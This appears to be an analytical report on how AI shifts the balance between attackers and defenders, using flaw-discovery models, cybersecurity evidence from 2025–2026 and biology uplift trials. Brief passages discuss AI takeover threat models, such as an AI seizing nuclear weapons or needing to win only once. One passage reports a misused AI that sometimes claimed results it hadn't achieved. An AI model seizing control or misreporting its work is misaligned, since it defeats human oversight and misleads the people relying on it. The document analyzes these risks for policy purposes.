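These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows N or p for a real system. The values in the middle column rise and then fall for the same reason as in the invasion. When the attacker and defender are both weak searchers, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender seldom fixes one the attacker has found. If both become very good, they find almost every flaw, and the defender has already fixed nearly all the ones the attacker finds.

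The last column matters for how capable safe AI must be. Going down the table, the skill defenders need rises, but the lead they need over attackers shrinks. Defenders need to be 80 percentage points better than an attacker who finds 10% of the flaws and 48 points better than one who finds half, but they only need to equal one who finds 99%. Christiano's hope that equally good AI is enough therefore fits the late stages, when attackers find nearly every flaw, much better than the earlier ones, where defenders may find the required capability hardest to reach.

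AI good enough to find 99% of flaws may be above the safe capability ceiling, which is a reason not to rush to build it.

Attackers have fewer flaws to exploit if both sides tend to find the same ones. If the two sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have none left to exploit, even if each had found only a few. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would help defenders, so they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

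### Where the pattern breaks down

The turn toward defense requires that full defensive effort at any one point stops an attack there, that the defender has the resources for full effort at every point, and that an attack fails overall if it fails at every point. For attackers to gain at first, there must also be some lower level of spending at which they can find a poorly defended point.

In missile defense, the defender probably can't put full effort into covering every path of attack. If each interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time and a ship fires one at each incoming missile, on average two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. The ship can't fire enough interceptors to close off every path, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect that adding missiles on both sides will keep favoring the attacker. They are less sure about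 swarms of drones, which can hover and fight several opponents in turn. They left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result isn't evidence that defenders will eventually have the advantage there.

#### One flaw may be enough

An average of one remaining flaw isn't very safe if a single flaw can cause a disaster. In the example where both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If both sides find 99.9%, the chance is still almost 10%.

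A flaw isn't a finished attack, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out in an update that attackers usually have to take several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how much protection several layers of defense provide. If each layer independently lets through a share p of attacks, and N independent attacks have to pass n layers,

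chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each layer lets through one in ten of the attacks that reach it, five layers let through one in 100,000 and six let through one in a million. The defender needs only one more layer to offset a tenfold increase in attacks. This is encouraging if AI mainly increases the number of attacks.

Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop. Small changes in the quality of either side can also outweigh enormous changes in numbers. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers who learn face 15 layers of defense. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of catching an attacker at each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%. But if AI made attackers stealthier and the chance of catching them at each attempt fell to 2.5%, Lohn's formula implies that about 70 would succeed.

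#### Flaws that nobody fixes

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. If the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with N × p × (1 − p/2) usable flaws, where N is the total number of flaws and p is each side's chance of finding any given one. For 100 flaws, the number the attacker can use keeps rising toward 50 as both sides approach perfect discovery. If the defender repairs 80% of what it finds, the number peaks at about 31 and then falls only to 20.

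Murphy and Stone object that the scaling result assumes defenders respond to a growing threat, whereas many real companies invest little in defense because they don't expect anyone to attack them. Better AI for finding flaws could leave such companies on the rising part of the curve while large technology firms move past the peak.

#### Flaws that keep arriving

The calculation so far also treats the list of flaws as fixed. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a more general result about a finite list of possible attacks on an AI system. Suppose that in every round of testing the defender has at least some fixed chance ε of discovering each remaining weakness, that it repairs what it discovers, and that later updates never undo a repair. Then with probability 1 it eventually closes them all. To be at least 1 − δ sure of having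 finished, it needs at most about

ln(N/δ) ÷ ε rounds

With a 10% chance of discovery per round, 93 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of closing 100 weaknesses, and 185 are enough for a million. A long list is therefore not much of an obstacle. If the list grows without end, the defender still closes each weakness eventually under similar conditions, but there may always be at least one open for a patient attacker to use.

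Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add the speed of the attackers. In their main model flaws appear at a steady rate, defenders discover them and put them in a queue for repair, and attackers gather around each flaw until someone fixes it. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if

growth rate of attackers < discovery rate, and growth rate of attackers < repair rate − rate of new flaws

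A defender who patches well but discovers vulnerabilities slowly still loses, and so does one who discovers them quickly but patches poorly. If the total capacity for discovery and repair is fixed, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity.

Cosandal and colleagues also show that speeding up attackers and defenders by the same factor can destroy security. The attackers' growth rate is the rate at which each attacker draws in others minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave. If these rates are 5 and 4 per week, growth is 1, which is below the discovery rate of defenders who find flaws at a rate of 2. If AI then doubles the rates of attraction and discovery but attackers leave no faster, growth rises to 6 while discovery rises only to 4. The average number of attacks becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay open for a long time while attackers multiply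 without limit. Real attackers can't multiply without limit, so the point at which growth overtakes discovery is more informative than the infinite average.

### What AI adds to the contest

In these models, AI mostly lets attackers and defenders do more of what they already do. AI may also change who has access to which tools, how much there is to defend, and how well old defenses work.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that when attackers and defenders use the same company's AI model, the gap between their AI capabilities matters more than the level they share. Defenders' work takes longer because they have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker can stop once the attack works. If the defender's work takes 40 days and the attacker's takes 20, AI that doubles everyone's speed cuts those times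 to 20 and 10 days, and the attacker still finishes first. In the paper's model, defenders do better if they get new AI before attackers do. The ability levels in that model came from a panel of language models, not from measurements, so the finding that early access helps defenders is more credible than the estimate of how much it helps.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers who use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to wear down the defenses they face. Deploying more defenses gives attackers more to wear down, so a defender's own spending gives them a reason to invest. Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and repair the weaknesses they find, but Bono argues that this only reduces the problem, because they have to keep those systems running while they change them.

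Bono's most encouraging result concerns shared information. A defender with 100 units of effort can spend ten on each of ten systems but only a tenth of a unit on each of 1,000. If what it learns from an attack on one system is fully useful for protecting the others, the number of systems no longer matters. But no single company sees enough attacks to protect the whole economy this way, and each would rather use other companies' information than share its own. A safe AI of modest ability might therefore protect more people if companies pooled what they know than a stronger one would if each company kept its information to itself.

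Defenders may also create new targets by using AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the chance of a successful attack through a company's AI systems as α ÷ (α + d), where α is how much AI the company has deployed and d is how much it spends defending that AI. A company with one unit of AI and three of defense faces a 25% chance. If it triples its AI without spending more on defense, the chance rises to 50%. In the flaw example, this means N grows while both sides are searching. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a similar danger in finance, where attackers' existing advantage compounds as both sides build up their AI.

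#### Why one measure of capability isn't enough

This arithmetic is less certain if attack and defense use different skills. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that one model might get slightly better at finding flaws, which may help attackers, while another gets better at writing repairs or detecting intruders. In that case, knowing that AI in general has improved, or that cheap models have caught up, isn't enough to tell whether attackers or defenders gain.

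Corsi and colleagues group the influences under six headings: what a system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and legal setting. Several of these can help either side. If anyone can modify a model, a hospital can adapt it to a new threat, but a criminal can also remove its safeguards. Corsi and colleagues expect attackers to have a natural advantage, since exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything, but they also think tight control over access can hold back even a very capable system. They give the headings no weights and leave measurement to future work, so the headings are more useful for explaining a shift in the balance than for predicting one.

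The defenders' lead may matter less near a performance ceiling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that once everyone's AI is close to the best possible in a field, leading developers can no longer count on having better AI there. Safety then depends on whether that field favors attack or defense. In the flaw example, the ceiling helps defenders, because attackers with near-perfect AI have almost no flaws left to find. In a field that works like missile defense, defenders would be worse off than they are now.

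Lohn argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that asking which side the balance favors probably isn't very useful, because the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a security policy, but a developer deciding how capable its AI must be still needs at least a rough answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer the balance as an open question, since work on defensive AI can also speed up attack.

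### Whether the balance has ever changed much

Another approach is to set the models aside and look at the effects of earlier technologies. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that there is little historical evidence of large shifts in the balance, even after technological revolutions. His main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though weapons changed from swords to airstrikes over that period.

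Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers in line with the growth of the economy and of the internet's share of it. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, but the frequency and damage of biological attacks have not noticeably changed.

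Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to defend the land they take, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that makes attack easier therefore endangers the people who use it. If AI follows this pattern, defenders don't need a large lead, and Barak's comparison of resources is a fair guide to who wins. Tabarrok allows that AI may be different or that there may be some threshold ahead, but thinks anyone who expects this needs a lot of evidence.

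#### What deaths in war can show

The graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because deaths don't measure the balance. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that strong defenses can make wars longer and so deadlier, as in the First World War. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage. They spend heavily on arms and still fight large wars, whereas a large advantage makes wars likely but quick and small. In such a world, the balance could shift a lot without producing a steady trend in the death rate.

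Selection effects also make the graph misleading. Governments decide whether to fight partly by looking at the weapons on both sides, so a terrible new weapon may reduce deaths for as long as it deters people. The graph would then show peace, even if the damage from a failure of deterrence had grown a thousandfold. The graph also can't come from a world where attackers once won completely, because nobody there would have survived to draw it.

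O'Keefe suggests that control of territory may be a better measure. Four countries now hold about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups could have held 100,000 years ago, which indicates that the strong have often been able to conquer the weak. For AI to take over, attack would need the advantage only once, for long enough, because a return to the normal balance a century later does not help a group that has already lost everything.

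Tabarrok's explanation also depends on attackers being vulnerable to their own weapons. O'Keefe replies that an AI might not be vulnerable, since it has no human body to protect, a difference Christiano also noted. An AI attacker would then have no reason to develop a defense, and the process that kept human conflicts in balance might not start.

One commenter on O'Keefe's post went further and argued that we can learn little from wars between people, because the winner almost always wants somewhere pleasant to live afterward. The commenter suggested that what people did to rainforests and buffalo may be a closer comparison. O'Keefe agreed that this might be the better model in the extreme case, but thought the balance between attack and defense would still matter before that point, for example in whether people could keep an AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons.

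#### Larger wars and missing measurements

O'Keefe also reads the graph differently. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, and several in each century since have done so. That would fit weapons becoming more destructive. A commenter offered another explanation, that wars used to be local, and O'Keefe called it a good point. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars drew in much of the planet. The rise may therefore have more to do with how widely wars spread than with their weapons. That is still worrying for anyone concerned about a global catastrophe, because a disaster that reaches everywhere at once leaves no untouched region to help the others recover.

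The record from biology and computing is also incomplete. A long period without biological disasters may mean that defenses are good, or only that nobody with the necessary skill has tried. Societies usually make a technology safe by using early versions and correcting what goes wrong, but The Course Correct argues that they can't do this with technologies that might cause a catastrophe.

Hacking provides far more attempts to learn from, but people have been slow to measure whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, admits in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* that he is often asked which side is winning on the internet and has had only a "hand-wavy" answer. He welcomes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that tracks trends in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences across the whole internet. Tabarrok's main figure for hacking, a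 military budget that grows by 4% a year, measures none of the three directly.

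## What cybersecurity shows

These models are easiest to test against events in cybersecurity, because companies count the flaws they find and repair, and investigators count break-ins. By late 2026, AI could find software flaws far faster than people could repair them. Once finished, a repair often took months to reach the computers that needed it, while attackers often needed only days to exploit the flaw.

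### A contest with planted flaws

Nobody can say what share of an ordinary program's flaws an AI has found, because the total is unknown. The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, avoided this problem by planting flaws in real open-source programs. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, calls it the largest so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help.

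For the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), the organizers put 70 flaws into 54 million lines of code, according to DARPA staff. DARPA reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost of each successful task at about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, which used a smaller set of programs, the systems found 22 flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024).

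These totals combine the work of all seven finalists, so a hospital that bought only one system would probably get less. The programming language also mattered. The systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, an older language that much of the internet's basic software uses.

Even at these rates, a defender would be exposed to an equally good attacker. If the attacker's tools independently found 77% of the flaws and the defender had patched only 61%, then by Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning the attacker could still use about 30 of every 100 flaws.

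### Early access for defenders

Developers have also given defenders AI that finds software flaws before releasing it to everyone. The first programs were fairly small. In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and OpenAI began offering selected partners its flaw-finding agent, Aardvark.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic said at the time that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers would soon have similar models.

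After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join.

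Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers. Mozilla's result is the most useful here because it counts repairs as well as discoveries, and because Mozilla controls Firefox and could make the repairs itself.

### From a discovery to a repair

Most open-source projects have fewer people to make repairs. The table shows totals for November 2, 2026, from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its own scans of open-source software.

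| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| The maintainers patched it | 629 |

The firms had checked about one in six of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of those reported to them. The reports included 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without an outside check. Some reports were recent, so more patches should follow. But Anthropic had already written in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify and patch flaws, rather than on how quickly anyone could find them.

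Many maintainers are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies repairing their own code didn't have to wait for a volunteer and moved faster. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than the Glasswing partners had.

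VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher about the project. Its widely quoted figure of 217 fixes counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard shows 629 for the same date, and both figures are small compared with 37,966.

VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two of them. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. I don't think we can tell from this number, because attackers should rarely be able to use flaws that defenders find first and keep confidential until there is a patch. We would expect a low count whether the project was working or the flaws had never mattered much.

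The complaint about wasted effort is stronger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Six more were real but of low severity. Anthropic's outside reviewers had judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real, counting flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Curl is only one project, but if half the reports are wrong, a volunteer who can study ten a week will find only five real flaws, however many the AI sends.

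About 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw and fix it. But if independent searchers often find the same flaws, an attacker may also find them during the wait.

### From a repair to a protected computer

A patch protects only the computers that install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are already known to use. Attackers are much quicker. The security company Rapid7 found that they started using high-severity flaws within three days on average, according to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026). *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) also draws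 on Rapid7's data.

If a typical organization takes 87 days to patch a flaw and an attacker takes three to exploit it, the organization is exposed for 84 days. The two numbers come from different samples, and most flaws never attract an attacker, so 84 days isn't an average for all software. But it indicates that an organization would gain little if the patch were released a few days earlier.

Some organizations never finish patching. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems, and that repairs were taking longer than before (reported in Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). IT service providers, which run other organizations' computers, are often slow too. In a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% of them took more than three months to patch critical systems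 (reported in Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*).

Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, describes data from 1,293 companies in which 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. These companies could still be fixing most flaws in under 90 days. Suppose a company discovers ten flaws a week, fixes nine of them within a week and never fixes the tenth. After three years, about 87% of its open flaws will be over 90 days old. The statistic is therefore better evidence of a neglected backlog than of slow work in general, but attackers can still exploit the flaws in that backlog.

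### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people involved in a few important decisions. Few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the AI sometimes claimed results it hadn't achieved. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts. Almost all the public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used.

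Six months before Anthropic's disclosure, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would make attacks more frequent and more effective in the period to 2027. It thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then and that skilled people would still have to take part. The espionage campaign roughly fits this forecast, since people still chose the targets and made the main decisions.

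Newer models may not need as much help. Anthropic's May 2026 update cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's "cyber ranges", which simulate attacks with many steps. This is strong evidence of skill, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a real network, where the outcome also depends on how quickly the staff notice an intruder and how they respond.

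Attackers don't yet seem to depend on such models. Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share may be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI planned an attack. The three-day average suggests that attackers were already much faster than most defenders before AI became common in attacks.

### Organizations that adopt defenses late

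The NCSC also predicted a growing divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't. Murphy and Stone explain in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* why the organizations that fall behind may be at greater risk than their past experience suggests.

Many organizations have survived with poor security because they weren't worth attacking. Suppose breaking into a small manufacturer costs $20,000 in skilled labor and would bring in $5,000. A criminal motivated by money will leave it alone. If AI lowers the cost to $2,000, the same attack makes a $3,000 profit, even though the manufacturer's security hasn't changed. Spending little on defense may have been rational before, and the manufacturer may get no warning that this has changed.

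Murphy and Stone also argue that these organizations can't solve the problem by catching up with today's best defenders. AI lets attackers start exploiting new flaws sooner, so a company that reaches the current standard in three years may still be too slow. It would have to install patches faster than good companies do now, or use software that needs fewer patches.

### Proving that software is safe

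Formal verification, the mathematical proof that code behaves as specified, could provide such software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the whole project took around 20 person-years.

The AI Cyber Challenge's 54 million lines are about 6,200 times as many as seL4's. At the same effort per line, verifying them would take about 124,000 person-years. This estimate is crude because the seL4 team also had to invent some of its methods, and most programs weren't written with proofs in mind. But the amount of work explains why people have verified only small, critical components, and why AI that writes proofs could matter so much. A computer can check a finished proof mechanically, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

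They would still have to check that the specification describes what they want. Murphy and Stone add that well-equipped companies may be able to verify their software, while organizations that can't install updates on time will keep running the old, unverified versions. A proof also depends on the program's methods being sound. Perfectly written encryption software gives little protection if somebody finds a weakness in the underlying mathematics.

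### The cryptography findings of late 2026

AI began to find such weaknesses in 2026. Encryption protects bank logins, messages and power grids by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, but nobody has built one. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published "post-quantum" methods designed to resist such a machine, and governments and companies have been slowly switching to them.

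In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the first results, which were improved attacks on a proposed signature method and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

In November the target was more important. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. Both rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them two weeks later, on the same day as the cryptographers' assessment.

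In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), these outsiders, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the new attack would need vastly more computation to break the current standards than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. The result matters because, if engineers strengthened the standards by scaling them up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

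The group expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the actual standards. It still recommends that organizations keep switching to those standards. A quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort than the new attack requires, so waiting for a perfect replacement would leave people with the weaker protection for longer. The group also advises combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one method.

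The research also helped defenders. Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice method with ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthened the case for methods that use unstructured lattices. A capable AI's failure to break a method is some evidence that the method is safe, so the review group asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each.

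#### The findings nobody has published

A second set of discoveries caused far more alarm. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but they still urged a faster switch to post-quantum methods.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's new standards. The companies are keeping their methods secret, and neither they nor the government has named the affected standards (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

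The different treatment of the two sets of findings makes sense. Publishing the lattice attack let other researchers study it while nobody could use it, whereas revealing a weakness in encryption that people depend on might help attackers long before everyone had switched away from it. A browser maker can fix a flaw in one product with an update, but a weakness in a shared mathematical method affects every product that uses it.

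But secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the public had to rely on hints and rumors, and warns that a panicked migration could be expensive and take important systems offline. An operator who doesn't know which methods are weak also can't tell which systems to replace first.

The December 3 statement from NIST (2026) didn't solve this problem. NIST had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to speed up the switch aggressively, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian notes that NIST named no algorithms and seems to have expressed confidence about the published lattice work, not the secret findings.

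Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies made these discoveries independently within a few months, so a third developer with similar AI could plausibly make them too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research.

#### How long the switch takes

The companies' own plans may be the best evidence outsiders have of how urgent the matter is. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, have moved the end of their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This suggests that they think several years is too long, though not that they expect a collapse within weeks.

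The US government has much later deadlines. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 as the deadline for all of it. Even with a 2030 deadline, the agencies may finish about three years after the two AI companies. Otto also quotes a security executive who expects critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff to have the most trouble.

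Some of the damage can happen before a deadline passes, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca compares three lengths of time. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years the switch takes > years until someone can break the old encryption

Suppose a hospital needs five years to switch to new encryption, each record must stay secret for 20 years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 15. An attacker who copies a record just before the switch can read it ten years later, which is ten years too early. Finishing the switch in one year would protect the records the hospital sends in the other four, but nothing can protect the copies an attacker already has.

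### How much depends on smarter AI

For ordinary software, a rough comparison suggests that faster adoption of patches would help more than better AI. If writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 87 days, a computer remains vulnerable for 101 days after someone reports the flaw. AI that wrote the patch in one day would reduce this to 88 days, a 13% improvement. Installing the patch within a week, with writing still taking two weeks, would reduce it to 21 days, a 79% improvement. The figures for the two delays come from different sets of flaws, but the difference between the results is so large that better data would probably not reverse their order.

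For organizations that can act on what AI finds, the required capability therefore looks fairly modest. Mozilla and business customers of Anthropic repaired hundreds or thousands of flaws with models available in 2026. They needed AI roughly as good as the attackers', preferably before the attackers had it, but far less capable than the AI Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act would require. This supports the view that AI near expert level can do a great deal if people use it in time.

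A lack of intelligence still limits defenders in some areas. The systems in DARPA's contest couldn't patch the real flaws in C code, and AI with better judgment would send fewer false reports to people like curl's maintainer. In cryptography, installing updates promptly doesn't protect against a weakness that only an attacker knows about. Defenders have to search for such weaknesses with AI as good as their opponents' best, so the capability they need rises whenever the attackers' AI improves.

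More capable AI could also make adoption easier, which is the slowest part of defense. It could test whether an update will break a hospital's old equipment, rewrite programs that nobody maintains or watch a network at night. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But most of this work requires giving the AI access to an organization's live systems, where a mistake could do as much damage as an attack. How much of it organizations can hand over therefore depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is, as well as how capable.

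Attackers may become too fast for any patching schedule. If AI cut the time they take to exploit a flaw from three days to three hours, even an organization that installed every update within a week would be exposed for most of that week. Defenders would then depend more on measures that work before a patch exists, such as safer default settings, detailed logs and a second check at login. Even a small clinic can require that second check today, which stops a thief who has only a password from logging in.

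## What biology shows

Once a programmer has written a patch, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine takes factories to make and somebody has to inject every dose. This is one reason most writers on the subject call biology offense-dominant. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more careful in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing one study that suggests offense currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

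### The study behind the claim

In August 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues published *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* through the research organization RAND. According to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, they found five differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favor attackers. A disease spreads by itself, while people have to discover, test, approve, make and deliver a vaccine. Creating something dangerous costs far less than making billions of doses and keeping stockpiles full. More than 1,500 known pathogens can infect people, and an attacker needs only one, while defenders have to prepare for all. An attacker who fails can try again, but a single failed defense could be catastrophic.

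Defenders' only advantage is that they have more money and better laboratories and can work openly, while attackers have to hide. According to the RAND paper, this advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use.

These differences are qualitative, and nobody has used them to measure the balance between attack and defense. The comparison of costs is also rougher than it looks. An attacker's cost per success includes the cost of failed attempts, so if an attempt costs $1 million and one in 1,000 succeeds, attackers spend about $1 billion for each success. The factories and hospitals that defenders pay for also protect people from natural diseases. Accounting for both could narrow the cost gap a lot, but vaccines would still take as long as they do now.

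The claim that biology is offense-dominant has less independent support than the number of people repeating it suggests. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange writes that people have long known this, but relies on the RAND study for the details. Moulange also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the same study.

Moulange adds that the balance differs between technologies within biology. AI that designs proteins helps attackers and defenders about equally, so by itself it leaves attackers with the advantage they already had. Tools that detect whether a pathogen was engineered and trace it to a laboratory don't help attackers. They may also deter people who fear punishment, though not Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

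### How much AI helps novices

Researchers measure AI's help to attackers as uplift, which is how much AI raises a person's success at a task compared with other available means. The results depend heavily on whether people work at a computer or in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which 57 people with little knowledge of biology worked on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025. The participants spent eight weeks on five tasks without human guidance.

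The table compares these trials with two smaller ones from 2025, using a list in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Trial | Participants | Setting | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence that AI helped |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | AI group tended to do better, but the trial was too small to be sure |
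| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Computer | People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | No significant difference |

In the largest trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

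Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

Newer models may help novices more than those in the trial did. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The lack of hands-on laboratory skill, which no chatbot can supply, was therefore not the only obstacle, and models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The trial is still good evidence about 2025, but it's a poor guide to what novices could do with AI now.

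### What AI companies conclude

In 2025, three leading companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out a serious risk. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that its models had reached the dangerous level. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Google DeepMind added safeguards after one of its models set off an early warning in the company's tests.

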